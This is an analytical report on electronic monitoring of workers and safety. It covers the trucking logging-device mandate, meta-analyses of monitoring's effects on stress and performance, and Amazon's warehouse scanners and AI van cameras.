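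The two findings may also describe different drivers. Bryan thinks speeding fell because carriers often buy logging devices as part of a larger system that reports a truck's speed to the office. That could well slow down an employee whose manager sees the data, but an owner-operator has no manager. This can't fully reconcile the results, however, because the working-paper version of the study found more unsafe-driving violations among carriers of every size.

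Drivers' own accounts fit the study better. Scott says some drivers told his team they would be "racing against the clock". In the OOIDA Foundation's survey, 78% of members said they felt more pressure to drive when they thought it better to stop, and 69% felt more pressure to drive in unsafe conditions. OOIDA opposed the rule, so these percentages are probably higher than they would be among all drivers.

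### Did crashes rise, or only fail to fall?

Weekly crashes across all the carriers in the working paper averaged 1,717 before the mandate, 1,912 during light enforcement and 1,703 under strict enforcement. Light enforcement ran from mid-December to the end of March, so its average covers one winter, while the pre-mandate average covers almost a full year. The strict-enforcement average covers only April to August, which may make it look better than a full-year average would.

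FMCSA's forecast of 1,844 fewer crashes a year works out at about 35 a week, or 2% of the total. A national average that moved by nearly 200 between periods can't confirm or rule out a change that small. The breakdown by size in Overdrive's *Study*, a trade-magazine account of the working paper, is more useful:

| Trucks owned by carrier | Weekly crashes before the mandate | Weekly crashes under strict enforcement | Change in crashes | Change in unsafe-driving violations |
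|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 154 | 160 | +4% | +35% |
| 2 to 6 | 242 | 247 | +2% | +17.5% |
| 7 to 20 | 254 | 261 | +3% | +11% |
| 21 to 100 | 373 | 369 | −1% | +14% |
| 101 to 1,000 | 374 | 361 | −3% | +6% |
| More than 1,000 | 244 | 240 | −2% | +12% |

Crashes rose slightly in the three smallest groups, which the mandate affected most, and fell slightly in the others. Even if weekly crashes varied only by chance, single-truck carriers would show a change of at least six a week, up or down, about one time in 16. Violations (last column) rose 12% at the largest carriers, most of which already had the devices, so only the single-truck carriers clearly stand out from the general trend.

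Much larger increases in crashes have received more publicity. University of Arkansas' *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds* gives 11.6% for independent owner-operators and 9% for carriers with two to 20 trucks. The 11.6% figure comes from comparing the same months of 2017 and 2018, which removes seasonal effects but includes the first three months of 2018, when crashes were high overall. The university also says that crashes rose at all but the very largest carriers. Many of the carriers with increases must have been using the devices already, so the mandate probably does not explain the whole rise.

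The working paper estimated, according to Land Line, that the mandate caused between 2,290 and 3,266 extra crashes a year, more than FMCSA had hoped to prevent. The more cautious published version finds that crashes at small firms did not fall relative to large firms "and may have increased". The weekly counts don't support a stronger claim.

Overdrive objects that the study did not control for miles driven. Scott and colleagues adjusted for a national index of freight spending and the number of registered carriers, but neither measures how far small carriers drove. Extra miles could explain a 4% rise in crashes, and perhaps even a 12% one, but they are a poor explanation for a 26% rise in unsafe-driving violations during a crackdown on long hours.

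Overdrive also notes that the crash counts include crashes caused by other motorists. This makes the data noisier, but it would bias the comparison only if the share of such crashes changed differently for small and large carriers. The OOIDA Foundation adds that researchers cannot tell which carriers were exempt. Exempt trucks among the small carriers would make any effect of the mandate, good or bad, look smaller.

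In a later study, *Efficacy of Electronic Monitoring*, Elking (2022) also used difference-in-differences and found that the mandate failed to reduce road deaths and may have raised fatality rates. This is useful support, because deaths are less likely to be missed than speeding. The national trend is weaker evidence. FreightWaves reports that fatal crashes involving large trucks rose by 5.4% per 100 million truck miles between 2016 and 2020, but that period starts before the mandate and ends in the first year of the pandemic.

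Before the mandate, researchers had found fewer crashes at larger firms that used the devices. Those firms chose to buy them, so the comparison has the same weakness as vendors' figures for cameras. The devices may also do more good in a large fleet, where a manager can use the data to plan trips around a driver's remaining hours. The mandate did not provide that planning help to people who own a single truck.

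The Truckload Carriers Association defends the mandate on different grounds. Heller and Sanner, in *Compliance does not, and never will, equal safety*, argue that the mandate's "sole goal" was compliance with the hours rules, and that FMCSA expected safety to follow as a by-product. By that standard, the mandate worked as intended. But FMCSA opens its own summary of the rule by claiming that it improves safety, and the agency counted avoided crashes among the benefits. Heller and Sanner accept that drivers feel pressure to speed and to drive while drowsy, and they expected the mandate to improve safety only after FMCSA changed the hours rules.

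### What carries over to cameras

Researchers could discover this problem because the crash records came from outside the logging devices. An employer who looked only at the logs would have seen serious violations fall by half and called the scheme a success. Many fleets that use cameras are in that position, because their main evidence that the cameras work is a drop in the events reported on the cameras' own dashboard.

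The logging devices measured driving time far more accurately than cameras measure distraction, so detection error can't explain the disappointing results, and more precise logging would not have made drivers less hurried.

Many camera systems also record speed and following distance, so a fleet that used one would probably notice the response that the logging device missed. Drivers under time pressure might then save time in ways the camera doesn't score, but the trucking data can't show whether they do.

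Whether enforcing one safety rule leads workers to take other risks probably depends on how much they lose by obeying it. Keeping to the hours limit reduced truck drivers' miles and so their income, whereas drivers lose almost nothing by putting down a phone. A full three-second stop at each of 100 stop signs adds five minutes to a route. A fleet that starts scoring those stops without changing the schedule should check whether its drivers go faster between them.

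The mandate relied on inspections and penalties, and many of the drivers it affected most had no supervisor. In the NIOSH camera trial, the clearest gains came when supervisors discussed the video with drivers. The trucking results are therefore a poor guide to what happens in a fleet that coaches its drivers and adjusts their routes. They are more relevant to a fleet that ties money to the score and keeps the same delivery times.

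## Pooled studies and surveys on performance and stress

Crash and inspection records show what truck drivers did after the logging rule, but not how monitoring changed their attitude to the job. Attitude matters because, in the van driver model, a driver who comes to resent the camera may take less care with anything it does not record. Since the 1980s, psychologists have tested whether electronically monitored people work better, feel more stressed or break more rules, mostly in studies of call-centre staff and students.

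Single studies disagree, so researchers combine them in a meta-analysis. They collect every study that meets their criteria, convert the results to a common scale, and average them, giving larger studies more weight. The scale is usually a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when two things are unrelated. For example, if three studies of 50, 150 and 800 workers find correlations between monitoring and stress of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, the plain average is 0.15. The weighted average is 0.07, because the smallest study found the strongest correlation and gets the least weight. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, researchers look for a reason, such as differences in the type of job.

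### No gain in performance and a little more stress

In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, Ravid, White and colleagues (2020) reported preliminary results from 73 samples and 17,512 people. In the final version, published in 2022, they analyzed 94 samples and 23,461 people and found no evidence that monitoring improves performance. Monitored people were more stressed whatever form the monitoring took, and they had better attitudes to their work when employers monitored openly and less invasively.

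Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*, reached similar conclusions from 70 samples:

| Outcome | Samples | People | Correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | 3,258 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Stress | 34 | 8,194 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | 32 | 9,497 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
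| Counterproductive behaviour | 11 | 2,815 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

Counterproductive behaviour means deliberately working against the employer, for example by slacking, wasting materials or humiliating a colleague.

A correlation of 0.11 is small. If an employer monitored half of a large workforce, about 54% of the monitored workers would be in the more stressed half of all workers, compared with 46% of the unmonitored workers. For performance, even at the top of the confidence interval, only about 51% of the monitored workers would be in the better-performing half.

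Siegel and colleagues argue that small effects can still do serious harm, because many people work under monitoring for hours a day over many years. But few studies follow workers for long, so it isn't clear whether the stress accumulates or fades. König, one of the three researchers, later reviewed the wider literature in *Electronic Monitoring at Work* (2024) and judged the overall impact on performance to be neutral. In an interview for Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity*, he says that workers may briefly improve but then become "habituated", and he points to growing evidence that police body cameras don't significantly change behaviour over the long term. A fleet that measures its cameras' effect in the first six months may therefore be measuring it when it is strongest.

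The averages also hide large differences between workplaces. Siegel and colleagues estimate that the true correlation between monitoring and stress varies between studies with a standard deviation of 0.18. If that variation follows a bell curve, monitoring would be associated with lower stress in about a quarter of the settings studied. For performance the standard deviation is 0.10, so the correlation would be above 0.1 in about one setting in seven and below −0.1 in nearly one in five. Monitoring could therefore make a difference for a particular employer even though the average correlation with performance is near zero.

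Performance in these studies mostly means speed, accuracy or ratings of call-centre agents, so the figures in the table, even if correct, don't show whether cameras in fleet vehicles prevent crashes. In their preliminary paper, Ravid and colleagues listed the effect of safety-focused monitoring on safety behaviours as a question for future research.

In the same paper, the category closest to safety cameras is monitoring for administrative or safety purposes. Its pooled correlation with task performance was 0.20, across ten samples with 1,848 people. That is more favorable to employers than the overall result, but the confidence interval ran from 0.03 to 0.36, and the category includes uses as different as police body cameras and videos that record how people do a job. The correlation with stress was 0.16, based on only four samples, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.37, so the evidence that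 safety monitoring in particular raises stress is weak. All these figures come from the smaller, preliminary set of studies.

Most of the research also predates AI cameras. Half of the studies that Siegel and colleagues pooled date from 2009 or earlier, and most took place in call centres or laboratories. In one study, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, and in another they folded paper aeroplanes. None of this closely resembles ten hours of driving with a camera tracking the driver's eyelids. Such a camera may be more stressful than a call counter because it films the face, or less stressful because it logs nothing on most days.

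### Stress from monitoring or stress from the job

Laboratory and field studies have produced different results on stress. In the table, "feedback" means that the monitoring system showed people information about their own work.

| Samples that measured stress | Number | Number from laboratories | Correlation between monitoring and stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory studies | 13 | 13 | 0.00 |
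| Field studies | 21 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Monitoring without feedback | 11 | 11 | −0.02 |
| Monitoring with feedback | 4 | 1 | 0.27 |

Siegel and colleagues conclude that laboratory studies probably underestimate the harm of monitoring, since students' pay and jobs don't depend on how well they do on a peg task. This is plausible, but field studies may instead overestimate the harm, because employers tend to monitor jobs that are already stressful, such as handling phone complaints while having to meet a target.

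An invented example shows how large this second effect could be. Suppose a company has 100 high-pressure jobs and 100 calm ones, and monitors 80 of the workers in high-pressure jobs and 20 of those in calm jobs. Stress affects 60% of workers in high-pressure jobs and 20% in calm jobs, whether or not the company monitors them.

| | High-pressure jobs | Calm jobs | Total | Stressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
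| Monitored workers | 80, of whom 48 stressed | 20, of whom 4 stressed | 100 | 52% |
| Unmonitored workers | 20, of whom 12 stressed | 80, of whom 16 stressed | 100 | 28% |

A survey of this company would find that monitored workers were nearly twice as likely to be stressed, even though monitoring had no effect on anyone. The correlation would be about 0.24, larger than the 0.16 in the field studies. Real surveys can adjust for type of job, but only for the job features that researchers thought to ask about.

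The result on feedback has the same problem. Siegel and colleagues find that monitoring has a much stronger link to stress when it comes with feedback, which would be worrying for dashcam fleets that send drivers a weekly score. But all 11 samples without feedback came from laboratories, and three of the four with feedback came from real workplaces, so the gap may reflect the setting more than the feedback. These figures are therefore not a good reason to drop feedback from a camera programme, and in the NIOSH trial the version that clearly worked included feedback from a supervisor.

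Neither meta-analysis had much evidence on monitoring for training and development, which is how many fleets describe their coaching. Ravid and colleagues' preliminary set contained no study that measured stress under this kind of monitoring, and Siegel and colleagues had too few to analyse. The finding that all forms of monitoring raise stress may therefore not extend to coaching.

Glavin, Bierman and Schieman (2024), in *Private Eyes, They See Your Every Move*, surveyed a national sample of 3,508 Canadian workers in all kinds of jobs about how much surveillance they felt they were under. Those who perceived more surveillance also reported more job pressure, less autonomy and more privacy violations. Together, these three stressors accounted for the whole link between perceived surveillance and psychological distress, so they could be where the stress comes from.

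If that account is right, a van driver under a camera might suffer less from being filmed than from the schedule the camera helps to enforce, and the employer could relieve some of the stress by changing the schedule. But the statistical model assumes that surveillance leads to pressure. Pressure could also come first, since a worker with a demanding boss may feel more closely watched whatever equipment the boss uses.

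Glavin and colleagues found that surveillance was linked to lower job satisfaction through the three stressors, but also had a direct link to higher satisfaction that offset this. These results don't support the idea that workers simply dislike being watched. Some may feel protected by a record of what happened, or may trust a measured standard more than a manager's opinion.

### What employers explain, and who sees the data

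Ravid and colleagues' preliminary analysis also compared different ways of monitoring. More openness about the monitoring and more worker control over it each had a correlation of 0.24 with better attitudes. The analysis treated monitoring as more invasive if it covered more activities, singled out individuals or gave workers less control. More invasive monitoring had a correlation of −0.22 with performance, based on only six samples. An inward-facing dashcam that continuously films one driver, who cannot turn it off, would count as invasive in all three ways.

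Kala and Lyons (2025), in *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance*, ran the experiment that best separates the effect of monitoring from the effect of explaining it. They divided workers on the freelance marketplace Upwork into high and low performers, then randomised whether each person worked under surveillance and whether the manager justified that choice by the person's performance. On average, surveillance had no significant effect on output.

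Clark's *Digital Monitoring is No Substitute for Engaged Management for Remote Work Success* reports that the lack of an explanation affected output in an experiment with 434 workers who were already using monitoring software. Low performers who had to keep the software without an explanation produced about 17% less than those who could turn it off. High performers who could turn it off without an explanation also produced about 17% less than those who kept it. High performers' output did not fall when the manager presented the change as something they had earned.

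Scientific American, which rounds the fall in top performers' output to nearly 20%, takes it as a sign that the software had some benefits. That reading is doubtful because low performers' output fell by the same amount when the software stayed on. Workers seem to have reacted to a decision that made no sense to them. The high performers didn't see freedom from monitoring as much of a reward, and said they would rather have more pay.

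A fleet that turns off the inward-facing camera for its best drivers could make the same mistake if it doesn't tell them why. The evidence is indirect, though. The freelancers worked online for a short time and had less at stake than employed drivers, and the researchers measured their output, not how carefully they worked.

A second field experiment with remote workers, summarised in the University of Fribourg's *Working Paper 522 is out now* (2021), is more discouraging for employers. Monitoring lowered average performance, mainly on challenging tasks, so an employer who looked only at easy tasks would have noticed little. The drop was also concentrated among people with their own motivation to do the work well, and monitoring left fewer high performers. In the van driver model, these workers have the most personal concern to lose, and they seem to have lost some of it.

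Workers also care about who sees the data. FAU's *Article published* (2025) summarises a study in which Mauren Wolff and Cornelia Niessen asked 886 people to respond to imagined workplaces. When managers had access to the data, participants felt a greater invasion of privacy, were more anxious about evaluation and accepted the system less. People may react differently to a system they have used for a year, but the result suggests a difficulty for safety cameras. Supervisors can't coach from clips they aren't allowed to see, so coaching may depend on the access that workers dislike.

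### Rule-breaking and hand-washing

The small positive correlation between monitoring and counterproductive behaviour has at least two explanations. Siegel and colleagues suggest that workers see monitoring as a sign of distrust and try to get even. But employers also install monitoring where theft and slacking are already common, which would produce the same correlation.

In one of the pooled studies, Chase Thiel and colleagues tried to separate the two. They surveyed just over 100 US workers and found that those under monitoring were more likely to take unapproved breaks, damage property and deliberately work slowly. They then gave about 200 other workers a set of tasks with a chance to cheat, and told half of them that software was monitoring them. That half cheated more. Thiel and colleagues think that monitored people feel less responsible for their conduct, and that fair treatment reduces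 the effect.

If van drivers responded the same way, some would leave safety to the camera and do whatever it doesn't log. But the experiment used a short task with strangers, and cheating put nobody at physical risk.

Research on hand-washing in hospitals gives a more favourable picture of monitoring while it lasts. Bradley Staats and colleagues studied 71 hospital units that used radio badges to track whether staff cleaned their hands when they should. Compliance rose substantially, but the gain shrank over time. When hospitals stopped the monitoring, compliance fell below its original level. Staff had apparently not formed a habit, and they may have lost some of their own motivation during the monitoring.

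Siegel and colleagues left hand-hygiene studies out of their meta-analysis because hand-washing is a single, well-defined behaviour, whereas most work has many parts. That was reasonable for a study of job performance, but many safety cameras also target single behaviours, such as wearing a helmet, fastening a seat belt or holding a phone. The pooled finding of no improvement may therefore understate how much cameras can improve those behaviours. The hospital results suggest that monitoring a simple action can get workers to do it more often, but that the gain would probably be lost if monitoring stopped.

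The hospital results are less relevant to hard braking, which is a poorer proxy for safety than clean hands or a fastened belt.

### The government review and its critics

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which does research and audits for Congress, reviewed how monitoring affects workers' health and safety in September 2025. For this review, *Digital Surveillance*, GAO found 249 studies from 2020 to 2024, discarded 67 as irrelevant and 60 as too weak, and used the remaining 122. It also interviewed 11 organisations, including research centres, advocacy groups and two security industry trade associations.

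| Effect | Organisations (of 11) | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk of injury | 8 | 13 |
| Higher risk of injury | 7 | 4 |
| Workers feel safer | 3 | 2 |
| Continuous surveillance harms mental health | 6 | 8 |
| Lack of openness harms mental health | 7 | 6 |

The count is 13 studies in favour of monitoring and four against, but most of the 13 did not measure injuries over time. They include a design for a radio-tag antenna, a pilot study of wellness monitoring for ballet dancers and several attempts to detect fatigue in construction workers. Seven of them also appear on GAO's separate list of studies showing that tools can alert workers to a problem. Like the detector tests, such studies show that a device can detect a hazard, but not that it prevents injuries. Two works appear on both sides of the count, as evidence that monitoring lowers the risk and that it raises it.

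The evidence of harm also has weaknesses. One of the four studies covers injuries and assaults among app-based delivery workers in New York, who face traffic and robbery whether or not an app tracks them. GAO acknowledges that many of its studies relied on self-reports, that few took clinical measurements, and that some did not follow people over time.

GAO's interviewees linked the benefits mostly to monitoring for safety and the harms mostly to monitoring for productivity. One researcher told GAO that software can set delivery times without accounting for traffic, so drivers take risks to meet them. Warehouse workers have made similar complaints about speed. But an employer can do both kinds of monitoring, for example by using a camera to penalise a driver's hard braking and a scanner to record every late parcel.

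Journalists sometimes make more definite claims than the research supports. Scientific American reports that brainwave-tracking headbands helped an Australian mining company cut fatigue-related accidents to almost zero, but gives no numbers. It also reports that electronically monitored truck drivers were more likely to crash, which is a firmer claim than the crash records support.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank that favours faster adoption of workplace technology, thinks that GAO underplays the safety benefits. ITIF's *How Data-Rich Workplaces Can Improve Worker Safety, Health, and Experience* appeared a month after the 2025 review, but it criticises a 2024 GAO report that summarised public comments. ITIF calls that report's framing alarmist and asks GAO to examine benefits as well as risks in its next one. The 2025 review largely does this,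 since it lists benefits first and counts more studies that found lower injury risk than higher.

ITIF makes a better case about definitions. GAO's term "digital surveillance" covers cameras and microphones as well as wearable sensors, and ITIF argues that a device that warns of heatstroke has little in common with one used to detect wrongdoing. The same objection applies to the meta-analyses, because an average over call recording, keystroke counts and body cameras may not describe any of them well. ITIF wants regulators to judge each use by its purpose, openness and context. But purpose is hard to establish, because a fleet can buy a camera to prevent crashes and later use the clips to dismiss someone.

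ITIF's own evidence for safety gains is thin. Grocery workers in back-support suits reported 30% less back pain, but the suits support the body and need not monitor anyone. Two other examples are case studies that Amazon and the energy company PG&E supplied themselves. ITIF also mentions fatigue detection in trucks, and the trials of drowsiness alarms give it some support.

ITIF accepts that current systems can penalise good driving, such as braking hard to avoid a deer, and wants workers to have a clear way to challenge recorded events that affect their jobs or pay. Eight of the 11 organisations that GAO interviewed worried that employers could use monitoring data to make employment decisions without human review.

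## Interviews and case reports from warehouses and delivery vans

Interviews can reveal what workers do when the screen shows they are falling behind, which an average correlation can't. Researchers, journalists and Senate staff have interviewed workers, mostly at Amazon, which tracks its warehouse workers with scanners and its delivery drivers with cameras. The interviews are good evidence of how workers respond to a score and the reasons they give, but they can't show how common each response is, because workers with a grievance have more reason to talk.

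### What a warehouse scanner counts

Cheon and Erickson (2025), in *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, studied Amazon's US fulfilment centres, where workers store, pick and pack orders. Over two years, Cheon followed three worker-run online forums and interviewed 16 people from 16 warehouses in 12 states. She had no direct access to the warehouses. Many people she approached turned her down because they had signed non-disclosure agreements, had no energy to talk or suspected she worked for Amazon. Thirteen of the 16 were in their 20s and none was a manager, so the study shows more about how younger workers understand the system than about how Amazon runs it.

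Almost everything in a fulfilment centre has a barcode, including the workers' badges. Software uses the scans to calculate each worker's rate, the number of tasks completed per hour, and to measure the time between scans. If the scans stop for more than a few minutes, the system logs "time off task", which can lead to a warning or dismissal. Workers on the forums described just over 200 items an hour as the standard for a new picker and 420 as the target in the busiest season, or one item every 8.6 seconds. One worker explained that breaks count against the rate. At 200 items an hour, a 15-minute break leaves 50 items to make up.

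Scanners leave a lot of work unrecorded. Workers scan nothing while they train a new colleague, restock a workstation or clear away empty containers, so they look idle unless somebody enters a code by hand. If a scanner logs its user out without warning, the system can make a detection error by recording idle time that did not happen. Even when every scan is right, there is still a proxy gap, because a bar of chocolate and a popcorn machine each count as one item.

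Workers depend on managers to correct errors in the record. A manager can accept an explanation and clear the time off task, or reject it and issue a warning. The system logged one worker's working time as an hour-long break. The worker avoided trouble because of a good relationship with management, but thought others might not be so lucky. Another said that managers edit hours in the system to improve their own figures. Human review fixes some errors and adds favouritism, and an overseer who sees only the edited figures can't tell which has happened.

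### Work games

Workers respond to the rate with what they call tricks, most commonly ones that raise the recorded rate. Some workers steer towards easier or closer items, and others rearrange their scans so that the system registers a faster pace. Other tricks stretch a break by a few minutes, sometimes with a friend's help. Much of this is gaming, but a worker who avoids a pointless second trip across the warehouse may be getting more done. Isolated workstations leave little time to talk, so workers learn tricks mainly from online forums, which can spread them well beyond one building.

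Cheon and Erickson interpret the tricks using an idea from the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who wrote in 1979 about working in a factory that paid by the piece. His colleagues improvised tools and sped up their machines to beat the quota, a game they called "making out". Burawoy became absorbed in it, and thought that neither the extra money nor pressure from supervisors explained how hard he worked. Winning relieved the boredom and gave the workers some sense of control. But playing the game meant not questioning its rules, so the workers accepted the quota and the employer got more output.

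Cheon and Erickson sort the Amazon workers' tricks by how far they accept the rules:

| Form of response | What the worker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Active consenting resistance | Accepts the target and exploits the system to meet it | Processing easy items first |
| Passive consenting resistance | Breaks a workplace rule unnoticed while keeping up the rate | Sitting on a sturdy box at a station with no chair |
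| Non-consenting resistance | Refuses to take part | Falsifying a clock-in or hiding in the toilets |

The boundaries are hard to draw, since a short toilet break counts as active consent and a long one as refusal. The categories are still useful because most of the tricks count as active consent, and a worker who spends a shift finding ways to hit the target has accepted the target. For the same reason, Cheon and Erickson doubt that Amazon will bother to stop them. Similarly, a van driver who learns exactly what the camera counts as a stop takes the score seriously, even while undermining it.

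### Pace and injuries in the Senate report

Burawoy thought consent, not fear, kept his colleagues working hard. Amazon workers described more fear to the staff of the US Senate's Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. The committee's *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024) reports that workers who meet their quotas get no reward, while the slowest 5% may face discipline and, if it happens repeatedly, dismissal. Amazon told the committee that dismissals are very rare. The majority staff under Senator Bernie Sanders wrote the report after an 18-month investigation. They interviewed 135 workers and received more than 1,400 documents, photographs and videos from workers, but only 285 documents from Amazon.

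Workers reported targets of up to 350 items an hour for putting goods on shelves, 450 for picking them and 600 for packing them on one type of machine. At 600 an hour, a packer repeats the same movements every six seconds, or 5,400 times in a ten-hour shift with an hour's break. One worker had to average 13 seconds or less between scans, and time spent on toilet visits and machine faults counted toward that average.

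The scanner measures productivity, but workers told the committee that they skipped safety steps to keep up the pace. Amazon requires two people to lift anything between 50 and 100 pounds. Finding a colleague takes time, and the colleague risks a penalty for leaving their own station, so some workers lift alone. Others reach for high shelves without fetching a stool. "You can't bend carefully and pick up 300 packages an hour," one said. The van driver model predicts this displacement. Careful lifting takes time that workers need to meet the pace, so γ is close to 1 and almost any pressure for speed reduces care.

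Early in the pandemic, injury rates at Amazon's warehouses fell 40% below their 2019 level, and in 2020 an internal team called Project Soteria tried to find out why. It analysed 28 weeks of data on about 423,000 employees and tested 42 possible causes. During those months, Amazon had stopped disciplining slow workers and, for part of that time, allowed unlimited unpaid time off. The team concluded that the pause in discipline had helped reduce injuries. In some warehouses, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first written warning about speed. Every 15 extra hours of flexible time off was associated with a 15% lower likelihood of a reported injury.

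The team asked to keep the pause and to test more flexible time off, but senior leaders declined. The leaders wanted ways to cut injuries without "negatively impacting rate/productivity". Amazon later reduced the share of workers at risk of discipline from the slowest 5% to the slowest 3%, but has since returned to 5%.

Project Soteria's size makes it valuable, but it doesn't prove that pressure for speed caused the injuries. A worker whose back is already injured may slow down, get a warning and only then report the injury. Workers with more time off available may also recover at home and never report anything. A later Amazon study found a strong correlation between productivity and injuries in one type of warehouse that uses robots, but weak or no correlation in several others.

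In a published reply, Amazon calls the committee's account selective and outdated, and says its expert economists found Project Soteria flawed. It points to a judge in Washington state who heard six weeks of testimony, threw out the state's safety citations and ruled that the state had not shown that Amazon's pace of work was hazardous. The ruling survived an appeal. This is Amazon's strongest point because both sides could present evidence, although the state's failure to prove a hazard does not show that the pace is safe.

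Amazon also says that its recordable injury rate fell by 28% between 2019 and 2023 while its deliveries got faster. But it attributes the faster deliveries to storing goods closer to customers and removing steps, not to pushing workers harder. Delivery speed is therefore a poor measure of how fast warehouse staff work, and the figures don't show whether faster work causes injuries.

Comparisons with other companies also don't separate the effect of pace from other differences between warehouses. The committee's staff calculated that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the warehousing average in 2023. Amazon prefers to compare them with employers that have more than 1,000 workers, since the buildings in that comparison average 1,400.

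Amazon says its targets are achievable because it bases them on what the team at each site actually accomplishes. If some workers use tricks to inflate their recorded rates, this could raise the target for everyone. Suppose 100 workers each process 200 items an hour, but 20 of them use tricks to record 260. The recorded average is then 212, so a worker who follows every procedure is about 6% below it.

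Some warehouses also put computer games on workers' screens, in which players advance by working faster. According to an internal audit tool that a low-level manager showed the committee, the games raised productivity by 20% over time. Amazon says the games are voluntary and not meant to speed people up. Unlike the game that Burawoy's colleagues invented, these have rules set by the employer. One worker told the committee that the games relieved the monotony but had also taken a serious toll on her body.

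### Cameras in Amazon's delivery vans

In February 2021, Amazon announced that it would put AI cameras from Netradyne in its delivery vans. The drivers work for small contractors, which Amazon calls delivery service partners. At the time, about 2,000 of these contractors employed 115,000 drivers in the US. IAPP's *Amazon requires drivers to sign ‘biometric consent’ form* (2021) summarises reports that drivers had to agree to facial recognition and that some were quitting over privacy.

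The fullest account of what happened next is Vice's *Amazon’s AI Cameras Are Punishing Drivers for Mistakes They Didn’t Make* (2021), which draws on interviews with drivers in several states and one contractor, and on internal documents. The Netradyne unit has four lenses. When it detects an event, it uploads the footage for Amazon and the contractor to see, and sometimes a robotic voice warns the driver. The events feed into a weekly scorecard for each contractor, on which safety and compliance count for 40%. The documents set out these rules for the top rating, "fantastic":

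| Measure | What counted as an event | Limit for the top rating |
|---|---|---|
| Distraction | Looking down, looking at a phone or talking on one | Fewer than 5 per 100 routes |
| Following distance | A gap of 0.6 seconds or less | Typically 5 or fewer per 100 trips |
| Signs and signals | Failing to stop fully at a stop sign, an illegal U-turn or running a red light, which counted as ten events | 50 or fewer per 100 trips |

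One contractor said that a "fantastic" rating earned an extra 15 cents per package, which would be $3,000 a week for a company that delivers 20,000 packages. A contractor with 30 drivers who each work five routes a week has 150 routes, and it loses the rating at the eighth distraction event among all its drivers. If each route takes eight hours, eight events is one for every 150 hours on the road, and even a modest rate of false alerts could reach that limit. One contractor told its drivers that anyone with a single event would lose their bonus.

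Drivers reported many events that they thought were unfair. Some got a distraction event for checking a mirror before changing lanes. Amazon's definition of distraction doesn't include mirror checks, so these were detection errors. The camera also misread yield signs as stop signs and detected a stop sign on a dirt road that had none. Drivers in heavy traffic got events when another car cut in front of them, which is an example of a proxy gap. The van was briefly within 0.6 seconds of the car ahead (about 26 feet at 30 mph), but the other driver had closed the distance.

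Amazon had an online portal for disputing events and said its staff manually reviewed every appeal. Four drivers and a contractor told Vice that appeals were usually not possible. The contractor said the number of events, the time needed to review them and the low chance of success made appeals futile. One driver said managers would not take up a complaint without clear evidence. Both accounts could be true, since Amazon could review every appeal it receives even if most disputed events are never appealed.

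Several drivers said they had started stopping twice at some junctions, once for the camera and once where they could see the traffic. Others covered the camera. A driver in Kentucky said most drivers at their company did this because the alerts were constant and the scores unfair. The driver also said managers dismissed complaints about the cameras because they only wanted the packages delivered. Vice had also reported that some contractors encouraged drivers to turn off a separate safety-monitoring app to meet delivery quotas.

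Vice's report shows that some drivers covered their cameras and explains why, but it doesn't show how many did. The article might have read much the same whether 1% of the 115,000 drivers (1,150 people) or 40% had covered their cameras, because a reporter could have found several of them in either case.

Amazon told Vice that the cameras had worked, and that since their installation accidents had fallen by 48%, stop-sign and signal violations by 77%, distracted driving by 75%, driving without a seat belt by 60% and following-distance events by 50%. ExtremeTech's *AI Is Penalizing Amazon Delivery Drivers for Errors They Aren't Making* (2021) objects that Amazon did not explain how it had measured these rates before it installed the cameras. Contractors had four weeks of practice before the events counted towards their scores. If Amazon took its starting figures from those weeks, part of the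 fall could come from drivers learning what triggered the camera. ExtremeTech adds that drivers might have avoided false stop-sign events by driving less safely.

The fall in accidents is more persuasive than the falls in logged events, but Amazon did not give the number of accidents, the mileage, its definition of an accident, or a figure for vans without cameras. It could have provided that last figure, because it installed the cameras in stages and just over half of the fleet had them when Vice's article appeared. Comparing vans with and without cameras in the same months would have removed the effects of season and traffic.

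### What had changed by 2026

Amazon's contractors employ hundreds of thousands of drivers in 19 countries, according to *What Trump Delivered for Amazon* (Eidelson, 2026). Bloomberg Businessweek used freedom of information requests to obtain thousands of pages of company records, which are stronger evidence of what Amazon monitors than interviews are. The records show that Amazon marks in red the places where it thinks a driver has lingered too long, and that it shows each contractor which of its drivers Amazon rates worst. Drivers in three states described constant surveillance and quotas that reach 30 stops an hour in some cities. Amazon calls such descriptions false and unrepresentative.

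The records came from a labour case about Battle-Tested Strategies, a contractor in Palmdale, California. In September 2024 the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that handles disputes over union rights, argued that Amazon controlled the contractor's drivers closely enough to count as their employer and had to bargain with their union. In April 2026 the board's new general counsel, a former outside attorney for Amazon, moved to settle on terms that favoured Amazon. The union is fighting the settlement. A ruling for the drivers would have required Amazon to bargain with them, perhaps including over how it scores them.

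The contractor's owner, Johnathon Ervin, says an Amazon manager insisted on deliveries during a severe storm in 2023, even though Ervin had sent videos of closed, snow-covered roads. Amazon says it plans for severe weather and that it ended Ervin's contract over repeated safety violations, including vans with faulty brakes. Whichever account is right, a van camera can score how someone drives in a storm, but it can't assess the decision to send the van out.

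In August 2026 New Jersey's attorney general sued Amazon in federal court. *New Jersey sues Amazon, alleging company suppresses delivery drivers’ wages* (Knapp, 2026) reports that the state accuses Amazon of using its dominance as a buyer of drivers' labour to hold down pay, and cites in-van cameras and AI monitoring as part of Amazon's control. The state also alleges that the drivers have more injuries requiring time off than comparable workers. Amazon denies these claims and says drivers finish the vast majority of routes on time or early. If the state can support the injury claim, it would be useful evidence about safety that doesn't come from the cameras, though it would not separate the effect of the cameras from that of the delivery quotas.

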